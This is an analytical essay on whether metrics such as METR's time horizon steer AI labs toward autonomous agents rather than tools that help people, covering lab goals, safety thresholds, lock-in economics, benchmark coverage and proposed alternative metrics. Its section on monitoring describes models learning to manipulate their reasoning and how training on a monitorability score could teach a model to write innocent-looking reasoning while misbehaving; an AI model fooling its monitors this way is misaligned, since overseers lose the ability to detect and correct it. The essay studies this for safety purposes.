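Company goals are the most direct evidence that a lab has committed itself to autonomy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two deadlines in October 2025. The company gave itself until September 2026 to build an AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern, and until March 2028 to build a stronger automated researcher. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. The project brought together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined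 a whole research lab inside a data centre.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal according to its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction a person may give, so outsiders have no clear test for disputing the claim. On METR's tasks, a typical model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, so a system that succeeds at five-day tasks half the time may reach 80% success only on one-day tasks. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, which is compatible with its claim because the definition allows any amount of direction.

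A metric may have influenced this goal, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI describes the intern's ability by how long a task would take a person, as METR does, and METR had published its chart seven months before Altman announced the deadlines. But managers have always described junior staff by the size of the job they can handle alone, so the similarity may be a coincidence. OpenAI also set the goal before working out how to measure progress towards it, which suggests that a metric did not prompt it. In the September report, OpenAI still called its measurement efforts preliminary. It noted that easily gathered figures, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret, while success rates on real tasks are more useful but harder to validate.

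Outside measurement groups had a smaller but better-documented influence. OpenAI adopted Epoch AI's classification of AI research to describe what its agents were doing. The classification divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A lab that sorts its agents' work this way can see which parts of research they hardly do, such as high-level planning. It might try to automate those parts next, although OpenAI hasn't said it uses the classification for this.

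OpenAI also has reasons unrelated to scores for wanting an automated researcher. It says that automated research could lower the cost of advanced AI, help with alignment and build defences against dangerous systems. A company that sells AI would also gain from making its own research faster, even if nobody outside ever learned how fast. The second goal involves less autonomy than its name suggests, because OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision. OpenAI could presumably make progress towards that goal by making agents easier to supervise, which the share of tasks that need an intervention roughly measures.

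### Safety rules

Safety policies can oblige a lab to measure abilities that it has no wish to advertise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take further precautions, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold when both of these conditions hold:

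- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points in one year, 12 in the second and 26 in the third, and AI contributed little in the first two years. Progress in the third year is 2.2 times that of the second, but only 1.9 times that of the first. If 14 points a year counts as a sustained rate, the company hasn't crossed the threshold.

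The threshold concerns research speedup, so a model that only assists researchers could in principle trigger it. Cotra calculates how much assistance that would take. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and AI research mainly improves the algorithms. Suppose better algorithms account for two thirds of progress and growing compute for one third. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires 2.5 times as much progress from algorithms (5/3 instead of 2/3). If algorithms account for half of progress, the factor is three.

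Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms depends on the square root of labour. Researchers' output would therefore have to rise by a factor of about six to nine, the square of the previous factor. Cotra widens this range to four to nine because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, and suggests about ten after several months because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Greenblatt's simpler rule gave only 3.5, since it doesn't count the growth of training compute separately. On either calculation, researchers' output would rise a great deal before the lab's overall progress doubled.

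People disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on research as consistent with current trends. According to Cotra, the company wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its S-1, which US companies file before selling shares to the public. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also disputes Anthropic's decision not to apply the threshold to its newest model, and describes the company's judgments in borderline cases as ultimately "a function of vibes".

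A high score at launch attracts customers, but under a safety threshold, a high estimate of how much a model speeds up research brings extra obligations. A lab therefore has a reason to prefer the lower end of any uncertain range. Safety thresholds give labs a reason to measure autonomous research ability, but not to increase it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations of whether the model has reached a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has one as well. Both companies have thus adapted a public headline metric for internal use, which is direct evidence only that the metric affects how they track progress.

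Measured capabilities can also change how a lab uses its chips. On August 7, preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led OpenAI to restrict the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total. No other public example links a capability assessment to a lab's use of resources so clearly. The assessment affected which models OpenAI trained and under what security, but OpenAI gives no sign that the assessment changed which skills the company wanted its models to have.

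OpenAI would surely measure its research speed without such rules, since it has made an automated researcher its main goal, and any lab that spends billions on research wants to know whether its tools are working. The rules probably affect what labs disclose more than what they measure. Without a threshold in its policy, Anthropic would have had less reason to publish a risk report that others could criticise. In May, METR objected to the staff survey behind Anthropic's February assessment and to the assessment's argument, which overlooked that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully. Correcting that omission requires measuring uplift as well as autonomy.

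Labs already measure uplift where the risk of misuse depends on it. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams work with the model on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said it would have been impossible to finish within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. These are estimates and opinions, so they share the weaknesses of METR's surveys. But Anthropic paid for experts' time to measure how much its model helps them, in an area where the result could restrict a release.

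## Do autonomy metrics lock research in, or would labs build agents anyway?

If headline metrics influence what labs build, how long the effect lasts depends on lock-in, the persistence of an early choice after a better one becomes available. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens.

### How an early choice can persist

Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that this layout became the standard for reasons that had little to do with typing speed. The inventor of an early typewriter arranged the letters partly to stop its metal typebars from jamming, a problem that later machines removed. At the start of the 1880s, hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States, and rivals soon offered more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

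David gives three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. A typewriter was worth more if typists already knew its layout, which he calls technical interrelatedness. The system became cheaper to use as more offices and typists adopted the same layout, an economy of scale. And typists could not easily relearn, so their training was an almost irreversible investment. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Expectations strengthened the lock-in, since anyone who expected QWERTY to win had a reason to choose it.

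Arthur (1989) argues in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that if each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can commit an economy to a path that may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies can't easily change.

How far an early lead grows depends on how strongly past funding attracts new funding. Suppose AI labs have so far put 60% of their research money into autonomous agents and 40% into tools that help people. If the chance that the next dollar goes to agents equals their past share, that share will on average stay at 60%. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of each share, the next dollar has a 69% chance of going to agents (0.36 / 0.52). Once agents have 80% of the money, that chance rises to 94%, and the tools' share is shrinking toward zero.

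Persistence alone doesn't make a choice a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats:

| Degree | What it means | What it would mean for video | Avoidable error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but no alternative was better | The formats were equally good and one happened to win | No |
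| Second | The choice proved worse, but nobody could have known | Beta turned out better only after VHS had won | No |
| Third | People could have known of a better and feasible option, but did not take it | Buyers had enough information to prefer Beta, or would gain by switching now | Yes |

They think third-degree cases are hard to establish. They deny that VHS was the worse format and dispute David's account of the keyboard.

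High switching costs therefore don't by themselves show that a lab is wrong to keep its current goal. Suppose a lab would have to spend $2 billion to retrain its models and staff for a different goal. It is right to stay if the change would bring in an extra $1.5 billion, but mistaken if the change would bring in $3 billion and the lab knows this. It might still make that mistake if the gain depends on rivals, investors and customers changing what they reward at the same time.

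The complaint that metrics lock labs into autonomy, to people's detriment, is a claim of third-degree path dependence, so it requires a better option that labs could recognise and adopt. It also requires that the metrics made a difference. If labs would have built agents under any metric, the result might still be bad for society, but it would be an ordinary market failure, not lock-in by metrics.

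### The comparison with Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He extrapolated from about 60 components to about 64,000 ten years later. The industry roughly kept to the curve, and in 1975 he predicted a slower doubling every two years. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he called Moore's law "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they worked to do it. Moore thought Japanese memory makers benefited especially, because they now knew that each generation of chips would hold four times as much as the last. The industry association drew up road maps for staying on the curve, and each company tried to get ahead of it. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports that Moore later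 said the law "almost drove" the industry.

One critic, who built a task for METR's test suite, argues that the time horizon helps cause the growth it is used to predict. In this view, it is enough for investors such as Sequoia's Grady and Huang to treat the curve as something to bet on, even if labs don't train on METR's tasks or aim for a higher score. The critic would prefer measurements that encourage a better direction for AI, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model.

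But Moore's law helped companies plan because they could tell years in advance what they had to build. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that this is much harder with the time horizon. METR's figures support this. A memory maker could easily tell whether a chip held four times as much, but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was far too wide for Anthropic to judge whether it was on schedule.

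The researcher also described what would happen if the metric mainly pushed investment towards AI that improves itself. Companies would ask METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and road maps with targets such as "16 hours by the second quarter" would leak or be published. OpenAI's deadlines for an automated researcher come closest to such targets, but they don't include a time horizon at a stated success rate. The absence of these signs is some evidence that the metric doesn't strongly steer labs, though outsiders would miss anything that stayed private.

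Someone who found METR's measurements useful asked whether METR should have made the metric so prominent. They considered long, independent work on AI research almost the last thing labs should optimise for. A METR researcher answered that companies already believed in self-improving AI and were aiming for it, but the public did not know this, so publishing the trend informs the public and helps policymakers prepare. METR also tried to limit the hype by not publishing a leaderboard, not colouring the models on its chart by company, and keeping many tasks private. The researcher found it hard to make the metric well known without some hype, but judged the project clearly worthwhile and did not like the alternatives of publishing less often or deliberately making a worse benchmark.

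METR's defence is a good answer to the fear that METR gave labs a dangerous idea, but it is less complete on uplift. A lab may have wanted agents all along and still have neglected the people who work with them because no equally famous metric drew attention to those people. The defence doesn't address that possibility, though METR has done more than most organisations to measure uplift.

A lab employee who joined the same discussion thought outsiders exaggerate how much labs care about benchmarks. Frontier labs have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom neither know nor care about the scores. The employee said the lab had its own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark, to work on long tasks and on automating AI research. A lab has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits OpenAI's public goals.

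Labs' choices still shape the curve, although another reply holds that capabilities follow from a model's size, data and computing power, which would make the trend closer to a law of physics than Moore's law is. Scaling laws relate what a lab puts into training to what it gets out, but they don't determine how much the lab spends or which tasks it trains on. Scale alone also can't explain why the same models have far shorter horizons when they operate a computer through its screen than when they write software.

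### Benchmarks and the rest of the economy

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, 2026) provide the best evidence that agent research concentrates on a small part of the work people do. They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of those tasks. They used a language model to match each sampled task to the fields of work and skills in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Human annotators agreed with the model about 90% of the time in a check of 90 tasks.

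*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives totals for three groups of occupations. Dividing tasks by workers shows how uneven the coverage is:

| Occupations | Benchmark tasks | US workers | Total annual wages | Tasks per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 1,658 |
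| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | $1,326 billion | 61 |

Computing has 27 times as many tasks per worker as management. The real gap may be larger, because Wang and colleagues put management at only 1.4% of 19,179 examples, or about 270.

Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, so an agent could attempt much of it on a computer. Yet legal work accounts for just 0.3% of the benchmark examples. The benchmarks also test a narrow range of skills. Most tasks involve getting information or working with computers, and very few involve interacting with other people, although almost every job requires it. This gap matters for uplift, since an agent that works well with a person has to explain itself and ask sensible questions.

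Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour work they can describe in a short instruction and check easily. In its summary, DeepLearning.AI attributes it to high demand for coding agents and expects benchmarks for other jobs to follow. These explanations are hard to separate because programming is both easy to check and popular with customers. A large wage bill in an occupation doesn't prove demand for agents, since companies may pay managers a lot and still not want software to do their jobs.

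The study also counts the tasks in benchmarks, not the tasks labs train on. Wang and colleagues call benchmarks a primary driver of agent development, but they assume this without testing it. If labs train on private tasks from many more occupations, their research could be broader than the public benchmarks.

### The investment in training environments

Making those private tasks has become an industry. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a code repository or a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, drew on information from 18 people at labs and their suppliers and reported that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000. In September 2025, The Information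 reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

The first two of David's conditions clearly apply here. A lab can use the same environment to train a model, to test it and to produce examples of good work for other kinds of training. It also saves money by buying the same environments as other labs. Suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive use, so a task that costs one lab $2,000 for exclusive use might cost $400 to $500 if its rivals can buy it too. A lab with an unusual goal would have to pay the full price.

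This demand is helping suppliers grow fast. Snorkel AI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, and coding data is among its most sought-after products. Halluminate, a nine-person company, tests models on financial work and builds training environments around their failures. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that four of the top five US labs with closed models are paying customers. Halluminate links a benchmark unusually directly to what labs train on, although few people outside the industry would recognise that benchmark.

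David's last condition, irreversible investment, fits much less well. Wu estimates that Halluminate must double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful. Barber and Denain report that labs may discard a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on environments that lose half their value every seven months. The value of its collection would level off at about $840 million, or ten months' spending. A lab that wanted to change direction could let its old environments become obsolete and buy different ones.

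Computing power costs far more than environments, but labs can use the same chips for almost any kind of training. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Expertise may last longer than either the environments or the chips. The people they interviewed said the hardest part of the business was managing task writers and checking quality, and much of that skill would carry over to tasks that involve helping a person.

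### Agents came before the chart

METR published the time horizon on March 19, 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had been building agents for some time:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web for answers |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use, which operates a computer through its screen |
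| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research and Anthropic's Claude Code |

The chart can't have caused any of these, but other agent benchmarks could have influenced them. Wang and colleagues' list begins with WebShop, a simulated online shop from 2022, and includes several tests of web browsing and software engineering that came out before 2025.

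OpenAI had already set out this ambition in 2018, when it defined artificial general intelligence, its long-term goal, in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition as an example of a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that lacks sufficient merit. It also applies the term to chasing top benchmark scores, which it says persists because it brings money and reputation. If the paper is right, metrics may result from the goal, since a lab that wants AI to outperform people at their jobs will naturally measure how much of a job the AI can do alone.

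Revenue gives labs another reason to keep building agents. Anthropic, which sells one of the leading coding agents, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). By October 31, its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached about $81 billion (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, EconoTimes, 2026). These figures cover everything Anthropic sells, so they only set an upper limit on revenue from coding agents. Still, at the October rate, Anthropic takes in $1 billion every four and a half days. The environment budget it discussed in 2025 is small by comparison, and any benefit from a better position on METR's chart probably is too.

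Anthropic's spending commitments may give it a stronger reason to build agents than any metric does. EconoTimes reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. How much computing power an assistant uses is limited by the time its user has to make requests, while agents can work in parallel and overnight. A company that has to pay for so much capacity has a strong reason to sell work that doesn't need a person's constant attention. There is no public evidence that Anthropic reasons this way, but if it does, the incentive would remain even if an uplift metric became well known.

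One weakness of the argument from revenue is that customers can only buy what labs have built. Labs began this wave of reinforcement learning with mathematics and code, their coding products improved, customers paid for them, and the money financed more training. This is the kind of self-reinforcing growth that Arthur described. Today's sales therefore don't show that a lab would have earned less by investing just as much in helping people.

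But labs would probably have started with code even if the benchmarks had been different, because programs can check code automatically and the people who build AI are mostly programmers who wanted such a tool themselves.

### One benchmark, or everything a program can grade

Labs are not locked in to individual benchmarks, because they exhaust them too quickly. Even ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than a year. But the kind of task may persist, much as typewriter makers kept the same keyboard through many new machines. Nearly all new benchmarks still score work that a model does alone, and most rely on automatic grading.

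The same methods are now spreading to other occupations. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A founder told them that labs focus on what is valuable and what they can quantify. Plato, a startup that builds simulated jobs for agents, raised $16 million in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). This growth should make training less concentrated on programming, which would partly answer Wang and colleagues' complaint. But it could extend autonomy to more jobs without making labs any more interested in uplift.

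Automatic grading doesn't have to favour autonomy. A language model can grade work against written criteria, which could include how easy the work is to review. Barber and Denain also report growing interest in environments where the model has to deal with a user over several exchanges. A lab could therefore reward some of what makes a model helpful without giving up automatic grading. But a simulated user may be more patient, or easier to please, than a real one.

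On present evidence, the case for lock-in to the time horizon metric is very weak. Lock-in to automatically graded tasks is more plausible, since labs started with tasks they could check, got good results, and kept going. But it looks like first- or second-degree lock-in, because nobody has publicly shown that a lab knew of a better use for the same money and turned it down.

### Where fame and demand diverge

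Coding can't settle the dispute, because it has famous benchmarks, paying customers and cheap automatic checks. Other cases separate these causes better:

| Case | If famous metrics steer labs | If customers steer them |
|---|---|---|
| Famous benchmark, little demand | Labs keep investing | Labs invest little |
| Strong demand, no famous benchmark | Labs neglect the work | Labs invest anyway |
| A famous metric stops separating the best models | Work on that ability slows | Work continues |

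Mathematics is the best example of a field with famous benchmarks and few paying customers, and the evidence from it is mixed. OpenAI put enough effort into it to saturate even the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But one of the people Barber and Denain consulted said that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said that the skills don't transfer as well to other work. Labs may also have used mathematics mainly because its answers are easy to check, which is a separate explanation from fame or demand.

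Finance supports the view that customers matter more than headline metrics. Labs are paying Halluminate for financial environments, even though corporate due diligence, the checking of a company before someone buys it, has no benchmark that the public follows. In Halluminate's August test of 88 due diligence tasks, the best of seven models averaged only 51%, which leaves labs plenty of room to improve. Management and law would be even more informative test cases, since much of the work is digital but hard to grade. If customers ask for help there and labs still spend little, the obstacle is probably grading, not the lack of a famous score.

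From May 2026, when the best models outgrew METR's old tasks, until METR published results from its new suite in late November, a lab could gain little from a longer time horizon on METR's chart. Progress did not visibly slow in that period, either on METR's new tasks or on OpenAI's own long ones. This natural experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs work on long tasks because of METR's chart. It doesn't rule out steering by metrics in general, because labs had other scores to chase and could expect METR to return with harder tasks.

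Evidence of an avoidable error would have to come from inside a lab. Suppose a lab trained two versions of a model at the same cost, one to finish more tasks alone and the other to produce work that people can check and correct quickly. It would be the third-degree case if customers got more done with the second version and would pay more for it, but the lab released the first because it ranked higher.

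## What would labs build differently if the headline number changed?

Labs would probably keep building agents if the headline metric changed, since customers pay for them and OpenAI has made an automated researcher its main goal. The change could have more effect on improvements that no prominent score rewards, such as making an agent's work quick to check. Labs already make some of these improvements, and nobody has tested how much more effort a famous score would attract. But we can work out from each candidate metric's scoring rule what a lab trying to raise the score would do.

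### Centaur evaluations

In a centaur evaluation, a person and an AI system solve a task together and are scored as a pair. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that benchmarks direct research and that most of them test AI with no people involved. They want researchers to use centaur evaluations more, because these would shift development from replacing people to augmenting them. Such tests would also directly measure qualities like helpfulness and interpretability, which is hard to do without a person for the AI to help.

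The name comes from chess. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of humans and chess programs, known as centaurs, beat both the best humans and the best programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that the players said they had worked out where they were better than their program and where it was better, even though the program was superhuman overall. Chess programs have become far stronger since, so the result is more an inspiration than evidence about today's AI.

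The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt and Brynjolfsson work, describes the design in terms of two inputs. K is the AI's budget of tokens or computing power, and L is the minutes of human time. We can write the human-AI pair's score as F(K, L). An ordinary autonomy benchmark reports only F(K, 0), the score with no human time.

Suppose two models have the same computing budget and these success rates:

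| Human time per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| 10 minutes | 65% | 70% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 85% |

Model A wins the autonomy test, but B wins as soon as a person has ten minutes to help. What a lab would do about this depends on which number becomes the headline:

- If it is the score with 30 minutes of help, A's developer could catch up by making A easier to work with. It could also raise A's success rate alone to 85%, which would be progress in automation.
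- If it is the gain from adding a person, B leads by 45 points to 10. But B's developer could increase the gain by making B worse alone, which helps nobody.
- If it is the human time needed to reach 70%, B leads by 10 minutes to 30. The best possible result is then zero minutes, so this version rewards replacing the person.

Putting a person in the test therefore doesn't guarantee that labs will work on augmentation. The score at a fixed amount of human time seems the most sensible choice because a lab can't raise it by weakening its model, but labs could still pursue autonomy. That may be acceptable if the aim is to get more done, but it falls short of what Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope for.

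One early test of this kind, *CentaurEval* (2025), uses 45 templates for coding tasks meant to require collaboration, and compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. Twelve of the top 15 participants reported relying on the AI for high-level strategy. Experts who read the logs agreed that strong participants reasoned with the AI to find better approaches instead of just having it carry out instructions. This suggests that a model's ability to discuss a plan, which autonomy benchmarks don't score, can matter as much as its ability to carry one out.

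The choice of tasks partly determines the result of a collaboration benchmark. *Cyborg evals* recommends tasks that are easy and fun for a person with AI but hard for AI alone. A benchmark made only of such tasks can rank models by how well they collaborate, but it can't measure how often collaboration is worthwhile in ordinary work. Once a new model can solve a task alone, that task also stops measuring collaboration, even if the score is still far from 100%.

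*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of work from the labour market, builds on Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal and includes human feedback and supervision in the test design. It also cites a 2020 study that found letting people give feedback could reduce their trust in a system even when its accuracy improved. A lab that judged collaboration by user satisfaction might therefore drop a feature that was helping.

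Centaur evaluations cost more than automatic tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that they are harder to reproduce, that many machine learning teams have little experience designing experiments with people, and that no simulated human is widely trusted for prototyping. An AI lab could also game the comparison by recruiting testers who already know its model well.

Cost is less of an obstacle for a lab than for a university. Reliably telling a 70% success rate from a 65% one takes about 1,400 independent attempts with each model. If each attempt takes ten minutes of human time, that is about 230 hours per model, or $12,000 at $50 an hour. If each takes two hours, the cost rises to $140,000. A frontier lab could easily pay that once per launch, so cost alone doesn't explain why launch posts contain no such score.

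### Uplift at work

Field studies measure uplift in people's own jobs, as METR's developer trials did. A headline number based on them would reward things that a short laboratory task may miss, such as following a project's conventions, explaining a change to the colleague reviewing it, and staying useful over months.

The weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as getting things done, and the easiest things to count reward volume. Suppose one agent produces ten code changes a day and another produces four, three of each agent's changes are worth having, and each change takes 20 minutes to review. The first agent looks two and a half times as productive, but its users spend 200 minutes a day reviewing instead of 80 and get the same number of useful changes. A lab competing on merged changes would build the first agent if reviewers were too busy to reject the other seven. This is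 plausible, since human review became less common at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests.

Counts of software releases or their users would be harder to game, but they respond slowly and depend on much besides AI. Field studies take months, so they could guide a lab's yearly plans but would come too late to influence most individual models.

### Reliability, guessing and monitoring

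A lab could instead compete on the length of the tasks its model completes successfully 98% or 99% of the time. Users can stop checking the work only when failures are rare. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and an unnoticed failure wastes ten hours. Skipping the check saves time only if the model fails less than 1.7% of the time (10/600). Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would mean fewer repairs, but this user would still need to check every result.

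A reliability metric would push labs to find and fix rare mistakes on fairly easy work. The 50% time horizon gives them little reason to do so, and can even fall when they fix those mistakes. METR estimates that a reliability test would need hundreds of nearly flawless tasks at each length. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 299 tasks in a row right (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05), so it takes roughly that many tasks without a failure to be confident that a model is at least that reliable. Because the tasks must be nearly flawless, labs could game the metric by dismissing the ones their models fail as faulty or unclear.

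However, a high-reliability metric still measures autonomy, and its ideal is a model that needs no supervision. Labs that targeted it would build more dependable agents, but the metric wouldn't reward a model for asking a good question or leaving useful partial work.

The rate at which a model guesses when it doesn't know is much cheaper to measure. The AA-Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

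guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions)

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Such large differences between leading labs' models suggest that a lab has plenty of room to improve if it makes this a priority.

A model could get a perfect guessing rate by declining every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The rate can mislead even without such gaming. Suppose model X answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 20. Ten of its 90 answers, or 11%, are wrong. Model Y answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the other 50, so ten of its 60 answers, or 17%, are wrong. Y has the better guessing rate, but a user who reads one of its answers is more likely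 to be misled. The share of answers that are wrong would be a better guide for that user, though a model could improve that share too by answering only easy questions.

A program can score this metric without human participants, yet the metric rewards a model for helping the people who work with it know when to check its output.

Ease of monitoring is harder to turn into a score. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, and another model can read these for signs of misbehaviour. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this monitoring as OpenAI's main way of checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. OpenAI also hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users, partly so that commercial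 pressure would not lead the company to polish the text.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

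Testers could measure ease of monitoring by provoking misbehaviour in some runs and counting how often a monitor catches it. The score would also have to include false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one run in 10,000 is bad, only about one alert in 112 is real, and people will soon stop reading the alerts.

If the headline number measured how well a monitor could catch misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning, labs would have an incentive to keep that reasoning readable, even where a model could work faster without writing it out. But training directly on the score would defeat its purpose, because the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while misbehaving as before. The monitor would then catch less, and the tests might not show it. Labs would therefore have to keep the metric out of training, which would take unusual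 restraint with a number everyone watches.

| Metric | Method | What it would reward | How a lab could game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur evaluation | A person and an AI solve set tasks together | Good questions, clear explanations, usable partial work | Recruit testers who know its model well | Human time for every model |
| Field uplift | Compare people's work with and without AI, or with two models | Work that is quick to review and fits real projects | Increase the volume of output | Months of data and a comparison group |
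| Success at high reliability | Run hundreds of tasks at each length | Fewer rare failures | Dismiss failed tasks as faulty | A large set of nearly flawless tasks |
| Guessing rate | Ask factual questions and let the model decline | Admitting ignorance | Decline too often | Low, because a program can grade it |
| Ease of monitoring | Provoke misbehaviour and count what a monitor catches | Readable, honest reasoning | Train the model to fool the monitor | Access to hidden reasoning and restraint in training |

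### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how perplexity would steer their research. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. It applies to the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

For a text of N tokens, let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Then

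perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N])

The part inside the outer brackets is the mean negative log-likelihood, also called the loss or log-perplexity. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the mean is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

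In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures on November 22 and argued that labs should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell from 0.986 for GPT-3.5 to 0.913 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.68 to 2.08.

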